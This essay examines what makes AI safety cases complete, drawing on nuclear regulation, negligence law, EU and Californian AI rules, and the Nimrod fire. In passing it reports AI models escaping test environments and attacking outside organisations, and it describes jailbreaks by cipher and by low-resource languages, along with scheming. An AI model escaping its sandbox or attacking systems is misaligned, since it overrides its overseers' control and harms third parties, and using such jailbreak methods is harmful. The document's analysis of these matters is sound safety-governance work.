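# Completeness in AI safety cases: finding foreseeable vulnerabilities and disclosing known gaps

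## What is a safety case, and when is it complete?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write them, and since about 2024 some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun writing them too. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. The decision-makers should treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise, so the developer has to show that the case covers every danger that matters.

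A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety cases*, the guide that the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, defines each of these. A claim is a statement that the author undertakes to show is true, for example that reactor fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and expected faults. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions and limits. The evidence is the facts, such as calculations, test results and operating records. ONR tells its inspectors not to insist on any particular notation, as long as a reader can follow the reasoning from the claims to the evidence. The top-level claim is the one that the rest of the case is meant to support.

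### A filter on a chatbot

In 2025 several large developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards included stronger filters on the models' inputs and outputs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full case for a hypothetical assistant of this kind, in which one classifier checks every request and a second checks the request and the answer together. A simplified version with invented figures is enough to show the parts of a safety case.

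- Top-level claim: for the next six months, the chatbot in the company's public app is very unlikely to give a novice useful help towards a biological weapon.
- Claim 1: within the app, the chatbot could give such help only by answering a harmful request.
- Claim 2: every request and every answer in the app passes through the filter. The evidence is the system's configuration and its logs.
- Claim 3: the filter stops nearly all harmful exchanges. The evidence is a test in which it blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, and 400 hours of work by a red team (people whose job is to break the safeguards) that turned up no dependable way round it.

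The top-level claim follows if help can come only through an answer, every answer goes through the filter, and the filter works.

The filter is a control, meaning any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Controls can also be organisational, such as a rule that staff must read flagged conversations within a day. A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, its controls or its setting that could lead to harm. Suppose the engineers trained the filter almost entirely on English text, but the chatbot is also fluent in Welsh. A risk pathway is the sequence of events that leads from a vulnerability to harm. In this case, a novice notices that questions in Welsh get through, asks for help with a step that keeps failing, gets a good answer, and comes closer to making a weapon.

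A defeater is a specific reason to doubt something in the case, which is different from a weakness in the product. For example, "All 1,000 test requests were in English" is a defeater because it undercuts the step from the test result to claim 3, even if the filter later turns out to work well in Welsh. The developer can answer it by testing in forty languages. The filter might do nearly as well in most of them, but the company might not find qualified testers for a handful. The defeater stays open for those languages until someone estimates how much risk they add, writes the estimate down and accepts it, at which point it becomes a residual doubt.

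### Valid, true and incomplete

A reviewer can ask three separate questions about the toy case. Validity is whether the conclusion follows from the claims. Truth is whether the evidence is right, so that the filter really did block 990 requests. Completeness is whether the author left out anything that would change the conclusion. The reviewer cannot settle completeness by reading the document more carefully, because the document does not contain what was left out.

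Suppose the company also sells other businesses access to the same model through an API, and doesn't filter that traffic because customers complained about the delay. The author of the safety case works on the app and describes only the app. Every sentence in the case is accurate, but the company's board concludes from it that the chatbot is safe and approves releasing the model on both channels.

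A valid argument from true premises must have a true conclusion, and this one does, but its conclusion covers only the app, and the board was deciding about more than the app. The author could have widened the top-level claim to cover the model everywhere, but the argument would then need an extra premise that the case deals with every route to harm. Clymer and colleagues include such a premise. Their claim C1 is that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one named pathway. Harm from an expert attacker, or from a stolen copy of the model running without safeguards, would fall outside that pathway. Their outline puts eleven supporting claims under the companion claim about the pathway and none under C1. This is reasonable, since their subject is how to measure safeguards and they leave threat modelling to specialists in each field. But an omitted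 route to harm would make C1 false, and rechecking the red-team results would not reveal the omission.

Most safety arguments are not deductive. A test result makes a claim more likely, but one further fact can remove that support. For example, "The filter blocked 99 per cent of harmful requests" is decent evidence that the filter works until the reader learns that all the requests were in one language. An author who omits that fact misleads the reader, even though the statement is true and the reasoning from it is sensible.

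In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers treated the questions separately when assessing a case that Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Two of the reviewers each checked the logic of every element in one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. Separately, the team drew up its own risk pathways to see whether DeepMind's threat model (the set of actors, failures and pathways that a case takes into account) had missed any. DeepMind's argument rests on the theory that a misaligned model would need both stealth and awareness of its own situation to do severe harm. A single credible pathway that needs neither ability would damage the case, even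 if the logic built on that theory were flawless.

### The four parts of completeness

A complete case includes every foreseeable vulnerability, control and known gap that could change its conclusion. Without the limit to items that could change the conclusion, the requirement would be endless, and authors would meet it by overwhelming readers with detail. The reviewers of the DeepMind case used a method called Assurance 2.0, which similarly requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. The word "foreseeable" also limits the duty to what a competent and diligent developer should have anticipated from the knowledge available at the time.

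It helps to check four things in turn, beginning with the scope: which system, users and settings the case covers, and for how long. ONR expects a nuclear case to set out the facilities and activities it covers, its boundaries, and any limits on its validity, including time limits. Reviewers of the DeepMind case could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The stated setting was "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and responsibility for Search, Android and Gmail. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers supplied their own definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident). On duration, they noted that some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe,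 such as situational awareness, also make it a better product, so the developer is actively working to add them. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would end its validity. Buhl and colleagues suggest one way to handle such improvement in their own sketch, which allows for a year of expected progress and requires a new case once the model has used up that allowance.

The safety case then lists the vulnerabilities within that scope, each with its risk pathway. For the filter, these would include other languages, coded text, a harmful question split into several innocent ones, and an engineer who turns the filter off during an outage and forgets to turn it back on. A mistake about scope carries over to this list, so an author who has forgotten the business interface will not list its weaknesses.

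For every vulnerability, the case then has to name a control and give evidence that the control works against that particular weakness. A case can easily appear to give this evidence when it doesn't. One premise of the DeepMind argument is that humans under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the diagram labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples". The closest thing the reviewers found to either was a short paragraph saying that oversight has historically been sufficient against all but the most skilled employees, which they called an intuitive analogy. The premise may still be true, but a reader who skimmed the diagram would have counted that control as substantiated.

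Known gaps are places where the developer knows that a control is missing, not applied, or weaker than the argument needs. The case should state each gap and its effect on the conclusion, often in a register of defeaters. The appendix to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains such a table for AI agents at a company it calls RobotCorp. One entry challenges the claim that the case has identified all residual risks, on the grounds that continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The paper marks this objection as open, rates it high, and adds that more evidence or better arguments would not resolve it. It also warns against taking an open entry as a sign that the case will fail.

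That warning is reasonable, but a complete case can still have many gaps, as long as it discloses them. It can also fail, because the disclosed gaps may show that the system is not safe enough to release. In the filter example, disclosing the unfiltered business traffic would make the case complete and would probably stop the release on that channel.

Whether a gap counts as known also depends on whose knowledge counts. In the example, the app team may never have heard about the missing filter, but the team that removed it knew. It seems right to go by what the company knows, since otherwise authors who knew less would have less to disclose. Nuclear regulators have faced the same problem. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) notes that one person is unlikely to have all the knowledge needed to picture every route to harm, so the organisation has to bring it together.

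### The nuclear principles SC.4 and SC.5

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces how they spread, mostly after disasters: to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, to the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and most recently to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Each time, the regulator moved away from detailed rules and instead set goals that operators had to show how they met.

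This change made the safety case's author responsible for its completeness. Under a rulebook, an operator that follows every rule has done its job, and a hazard that the rules do not mention is the rule-writer's oversight. Buhl and colleagues report that critics objected to this older approach because it gave developers little reason to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. When the operator writes the argument, it has to identify the hazards itself because nobody else has listed them.

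Under Principle SC.4 of ONR's principles (2014 edition, revised in January 2020), a safety case should be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". To achieve this, ONR expects authors to identify hazards and the ways equipment can fail through a thorough and systematic process. Under Principle SC.5, authors should identify "areas of optimism and uncertainty, together with their significance", as well as strengths and any deliberate caution in the estimates. ONR explains that an unbalanced case can mislead people who rely on it to make decisions and can hide where more work is needed. It adds that authors should state potential weaknesses clearly, for instance in the summary or main conclusions, and explain what they are doing about unresolved issues.

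"Demonstrably" means that the author must give the reader grounds for believing that the list is complete, as well as the list itself. "Together with their significance" means that an author who discloses a gap, such as some traffic having no filter, must also explain how it affects the top-level claim.

ONR is revising this wording. It opened a consultation on a new edition on 27 July 2026, with plans to publish the final text by the end of the year. In the draft, SC.4 concerns the stages of an installation's life, completeness moves to SC.5 as one of nine qualities, and uncertainty moves to SC.7. The draft defines a complete case as one that covers every activity and way of operating, every fault and hazard, the functions that keep the installation safe, the measures that deliver those functions, and legal requirements. This definition is more concrete than anything in the old principle,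 but the draft drops "demonstrably" and the phrase about significance. ONR presents the revision as a simplification, and its June 2026 guide for inspectors still calls for authors to identify weaknesses clearly, so what it expects in practice may hardly change. The guide also lists symptoms of a poor case, including an incomplete scope and a "good news culture" in which authors underplay difficulties or argue them away.

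### The arrival in frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the general argument for using safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. In the same year the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on them. AISI took its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the same definition and sets out the company's aim of building safety cases for misuse. The three adjectives do not include "complete", but AISI covered the idea separately. It called for searches for evidence that a system is not safe, including red teams and opposing arguments, and for a positive argument that the search itself was reliable, for example that the red team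 was capable and had good reason to try hard. This is close to what "demonstrably" means in the nuclear principle.

Leading developers now publish documents of this kind, and legal duties have begun to follow. DeepMind has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic publishes similar risk reports, which the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed. A published case may not have informed any decision. Outside reviewers of DeepMind's case could not tell whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise.

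Safety engineers have criticised how safety cases are used for frontier AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most frontier AI cases begin at deployment, so a system passes as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. Habli and colleagues make a related complaint, that these cases examine what a model can do in isolation from any specific place where people will use it. This second complaint is harder to address, because a general-purpose model has no single setting, and a developer that releases one to the public cannot list every use in advance. Developers have less excuse for leaving out the period before deployment, because they chose the training data and methods and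 can write down which hazards they considered when they did.

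## What do the rules require, and what is reasonably foreseeable?

A competent developer should anticipate what is "reasonably foreseeable", a limit that comes from the law of negligence. Courts in Britain and America have been working out what that phrase means for about a century, and AI laws in Europe and California now use it or something close to it.

### An accident in 1947

Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley each had a minor operation at a hospital in Chesterfield on 13 October 1947, and the spinal anaesthetic paralysed both of them from the waist down. The hospital stored the sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep the outsides sterile. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist had checked for visible cracks, and doctors at the time did not know that invisible ones could form. A textbook drew attention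 to the danger in 1951. In 1954 the Court of Appeal held in *Roe v Minister of Health* that nobody had been negligent. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital making the same mistake in 1954 would be negligent, because by then it ought to have known of the danger.

Denning also noted that the hospital could have dyed the phenol deep blue to reveal any leak. This control was cheap, but the hospital had no reason to use it until somebody described the weakness. After 1951, storing such ampoules in phenol was a foreseeable danger.

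The standard lies between reporting only known vulnerabilities and reporting every conceivable one. Known vulnerabilities are those somebody in the company has already noticed, such as the unfiltered business traffic in the chatbot example. No author could finish a list of every conceivable vulnerability. Invisible cracks were conceivable in 1947, but the anaesthetist had no particular reason to worry about them. With chatbots, fewer vulnerabilities are merely conceivable than one might expect, because researchers have already published some attacks that sound far-fetched. One from 2023 involves teaching a model a secret cipher and then asking it harmful questions in that cipher.

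A risk can be foreseeable without being probable. Courts ask first whether the defendant should have anticipated a risk and then, separately, whether it should have done something about it. It may be reasonable to leave a small foreseeable risk alone if removing it would be very expensive. A safety case should also keep these questions separate. An author who thinks a Welsh filter isn't worth adding still has to list Welsh as a vulnerability, since the people making the decision may disagree.

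### Four tests

English negligence law suggests four questions that an author or reviewer can ask about any vulnerability, although it does not bind a court interpreting an EU regulation or a Californian statute. If the answer to any of these questions was yes on the date of the decision, the vulnerability should be on the list.

- Has it happened elsewhere? In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, after getting out of a test environment. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Any developer that tests its models' hacking ability now has to treat an escape as foreseeable.
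- Has someone warned of it? The warning could come from an employee, a customer, a regulator or an outside researcher, but it has to be specific enough to act on. "AI could be dangerous" is too vague, whereas a log entry showing a model outside its sandbox is not, and OpenAI had seen such escapes in late May, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
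- Does a recognised method of analysis reveal it? Safety engineers have long worked through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail. Someone who listed every route by which a request can reach the chatbot would find the unfiltered business channel in an afternoon.
- Is it described in published research? Researchers showed in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic often got them past GPT-4's safeguards. A developer writing a safety case in 2026 cannot call the Welsh problem a surprise.

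The 1947 accident fails all four tests. There was no record of earlier cases or warnings, the usual inspection could not find the cracks, and the textbook was not published until four years later.

The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because thousands of papers on AI safety appear every year and nobody reads them all. Under a fair reading of "competent", a company with hundreds of safety staff would be expected to do more than a start-up, and both would have some time to act after a paper is published. That time is getting shorter, because a frontier developer can have its own models search the literature overnight. Not having seen a paper is therefore a weaker excuse than it would have been for a hospital in 1951.

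### Judging after the event

Most people who apply these tests will do so after something has gone wrong, when the failure will look more obvious than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect in legal judgements in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that a flood had since happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent in not paying for the precaution. The facts were otherwise the same, but about a quarter of the first group wanted the precaution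 and more than half of the second group found the city negligent. A warning about hindsight made no noticeable difference.

Warnings don't help much, so developers have to rely on records. An author can date the list of vulnerabilities, note which sources the team searched and up to what date, and write down why the team rejected each candidate. A reviewer two years later can then compare the list with what was available on that date. The record can also count against the developer, because an entry such as "considered other languages, no time to test" shows that the developer foresaw the problem.

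The duty to disclose known gaps partly rewards developers that don't look for them, since a company that investigates less has less to disclose and less of a record that could be used against it. The duty to identify foreseeable vulnerabilities closes much of this loophole because it is objective. It depends on what a competent developer would have found, so a company that skipped the search is as much at fault as one that searched, found the weakness and kept quiet.

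I̶n practice the reply is weaker than in principle.

To show that a developer missed something, somebody else has to do the search the developer skipped. If no company looks for a kind of weakness, there may be no recorded incidents, no warnings and no papers, in which case three of the four tests come back negative. The third test still works, because a method of analysis borrowed from aviation or chemical engineering doesn't depend on AI companies having looked for it.

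### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies the standard to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition is circular because it repeats "reasonably foreseeable", but it does require providers to consider other AI systems as well as people.

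Article 9 sets out risk management for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must evaluate the risks that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse, along with any found through monitoring after release. It must also adopt measures against the risks it has identified, test the system, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Recital 65* adds that the instructions for use should include known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so that the organisation using the system can take them into account.

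Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, so a provider that followed it exactly might leave out a hazard it cannot fix. A nuclear operator has to include such a hazard in its safety case, because the hazard may be the reason not to build the plant.

Article 9 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026.

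Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include the frontier models. Providers must evaluate the model, including with documented adversarial testing, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" that may stem from its development, release or use (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The same source gives the definition of systemic risk, which refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", so the "reasonably foreseeable" standard applies even though the duty itself says "possible".

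### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a voluntary code fills in the detail. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Signing the code does not prove compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

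The chapter begins with a structured search for risks, in which signatories list the risks that the model could pose. They draw on information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses, and on anything relevant that the EU's AI Office or its scientific panel has told them. Other suggested sources include literature reviews, incident databases and interviews with experts. These sources correspond closely to three of the four tests (past events, warnings and published research). The fourth test appears in the requirement to use state-of-the-art methods to model each risk. Signatories must also include four specified risks whatever they find: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

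The signatory then develops scenarios for each risk, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate". In the chatbot example, the signatory would have to list biological weapons as a risk and describe how a novice might get help. It would not have to list Welsh, coded text or the unfiltered business channel separately. The Code therefore requires a full list of risks, but requires a full list of vulnerabilities only to the extent that the scenarios need one.

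The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which is the closest thing in AI regulation to a safety case. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must describe every safety measure, how well it withstands deliberate attack, and its limitations. The developer must also provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which makes it harder to show the regulator only favorable transcripts.

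The nuclear principle SC.5 also calls for an account of how much each limitation matters. The Code addresses this only indirectly, through a safety margin. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must include a margin for the possibility that its tests underestimated the model or that someone could bypass or disable a control. The report must give details of this margin. A developer could still describe a limitation and the margin in separate chapters without explaining how they relate, although an alert regulator could ask for that explanation.

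The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators who tested the model. If no outside evaluators were involved, the developer must show that it met one of the Code's conditions for not using them. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, published only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

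Compared with older safety-case practice, the rules are weakest on timing. The developer must finish its risk assessment before release, but the AI Office need not receive the report until the day of release, and it can accept an interim version followed by the full report up to 15 business days later. Nuclear regulators normally review the safety case before they decide whether to give approval.

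### California, New York and Illinois

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

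- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count. The definition omits "reasonably", but a court may well read the word into it.

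A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far third parties took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The Act therefore requires the developer to summarise whatever it assessed, but not to list every vulnerability or disclose the underlying evidence that its controls work.

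SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, but it imposes no general duty to disclose gaps. A company that announced "our filter checks every request" while its business traffic went unfiltered would break this rule if the statement was material. The outcome is less clear for a company that announced "our filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests in the app" and did not mention the business channel. American securities law treats a half-truth of that kind as misleading but generally does not punish pure silence, and a Californian court might take the same approach.

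The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An author who honestly didn't know about the business channel acted in good faith, but would still have to show that not checking was reasonable. The objective standard therefore protects against wilful ignorance here as well, at least where the developer chooses to make a statement.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and the penalty section applies only to large developers. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3 per cent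 of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The enacted version has no such requirement. Developers must explain their approach to using third parties, but the Act does not set a minimum.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026). As a bill, New York's RAISE Act had a narrower test, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A developer could have used that wording to leave out an unlikely but terrible pathway to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that moved it towards the Californian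 model, so its requirements on lists, evidence, gaps and outside review are much the same as SB 53's. Illinois went further on outside review. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act provides for annual third-party audits and explicitly covers development as well as deployment, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese business-news site. The main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment, according to the same analysis.

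None of the four main texts requires a full list of vulnerabilities in the sense that the nuclear principles do.

| Rule | Full list of vulnerabilities? | Evidence that controls work? | Disclosure of gaps? | Outside review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | No, but all known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the provider can reduce | Yes, through testing | Partly, in the instructions for use | Not in this article |
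| AI Act, Article 55 | No, but possible systemic risks and their sources | Partly, through documented adversarial testing | No, apart from serious incidents | Not in this article |
| EU Code, Samwald and colleagues | No, but all systemic risks, with scenarios | Yes, with results and samples | Yes, to the AI Office | Yes, with exceptions |
| SB 53, State of California | No | Summaries only | No, but a ban on misleading statements | No, but disclosure of third parties' part |

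### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

Developers have begun writing documents to meet several of these rules at once. OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, and described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document serves both as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the one that the Code requires. It covers the Code's four specified risks and follows California in referring to "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. Its example of such harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also counts serious injuries towards the 50, but OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so it may not intend them as a limit.

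OpenAI's framework matches the Code well on the justification for release. OpenAI commits to documenting why the remaining risks are acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It also treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may bring out more. The framework is much vaguer about the search for risks. It mentions "a variety of structured processes" and a holistic assessment, and lists the kinds of people OpenAI consults, but it doesn't give enough detail for a reader to repeat the search or tell where it stopped.

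OpenAI does disclose a significant gap. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four specified systemic risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, which it thinks companies can often handle better by monitoring after release. That may be sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code (Samwald et al.), which requires an estimate for every systemic risk and allows a signatory to use something other than measurable risk tiers only for risks outside those four. OpenAI does not explain how the gap affects the judgement that a model's overall risk is acceptable.

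OpenAI's commitments also differ from the Code in two less obvious ways. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts, which is enough for California, but the Code requires a developer to have grounds for going without outside evaluators. The Code also excuses a company from its six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, whereas OpenAI's exception requires only that capabilities have not changed materially. A model that had become more inclined to deceive, but not more capable, would therefore fall within OpenAI's exception but not the Code's. However, OpenAI separately promises an update if it has reason to think the basis for accepting the risks has weakened materially.

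The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal models where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. OpenAI does not define those cases. The Hugging Face breach two months later came from models that were being tested, so it matters which internal models the framework covers.

### Enforcement at the end of 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. By the end of August it had sent its first requests for information to providers of advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies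 monitor the use of their models.

The European Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's breaches. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes the Commission as saying that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

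Access to documents may not be enough to judge whether they are complete. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. A regulator can therefore receive every document it asked for and still not learn why a developer stopped looking for vulnerabilities when it did. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without prescribing how developers make them.

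Incident reporting has a similar problem. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

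The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to models that a company has not released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both summer breaches happened during testing, so on a strict reading the duties in Article 55 did not yet apply to those models. But Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Andrš (2026) also argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. If the strict reading prevails, a developer could comply fully with EU law even if its safety case omitted the test environments its models had already escaped from.

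## What has happened when gaps were missed or hidden?

A safety case can be incomplete because its authors hid a gap or did not know about it, or because the people in charge did nothing about a reported weakness. British engineers' usual example of concealment is the Nimrod, an RAF patrol aircraft that caught fire in the air the year after its safety case was finished. The AI examples date from 2026. Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological weapons had not covered about 50,000 people for eleven months, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems after OpenAI employees had complained about how their employer monitored its tests.

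### The Nimrod fire and the hazards left open

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire during a routine mission over Helmand province, Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died, the largest loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, and enemy fire was not involved (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

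Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official review of the loss and published it in October 2009. The government asked him to examine the hazard analysis, the safety case and the responses to any earlier incidents that might have revealed the danger. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the government also asked him to assess how military and civilian safety cases are compiled in general. That wider brief helps explain why engineers in other industries still read the Review.

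BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, wrote the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team that managed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and "missed the key dangers".

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, in which it listed the hazards and assessed them. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", according to a passage from the Review reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. An open hazard is one that the engineers have not yet shown to be under control, and an unclassified hazard has no risk rating. The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together, but at least 40 per cent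 of the hazards needed more work. Hazard H73, which was in both groups, concerned a fire at the hot-air duct, the same duct that later ignited XV230's fuel.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the Ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job and they could sign it off. The Review found that the company deliberately hid from its customer how many hazards it had left open. But the reports marked those hazards as open, so a customer or adviser who checked each hazard could have counted them. A company can therefore record a gap in an appendix of its safety case and still hide it from the people who make the decision.

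The Review found that QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports, had sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and had asked no searching questions there. The Ministry's team had given the project to a fairly junior person with little supervision. The team signed off BAE's work and then rated the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis the Review called unrealistic. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes the fire as a technical failure with deeper organisational and managerial causes.

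Everyone involved also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years. A long record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it looks when the accident is rare. If a fleet has made n flights without a certain kind of accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 15,000 flights without a fatal fire, the chance of one could therefore still be about 1 in 5,000 per flight. The RAF had also modified the aircraft for air-to-air refuelling during the Falklands War, and the Review thought that fuel overflowing during refuelling was the most likely source of the leak.

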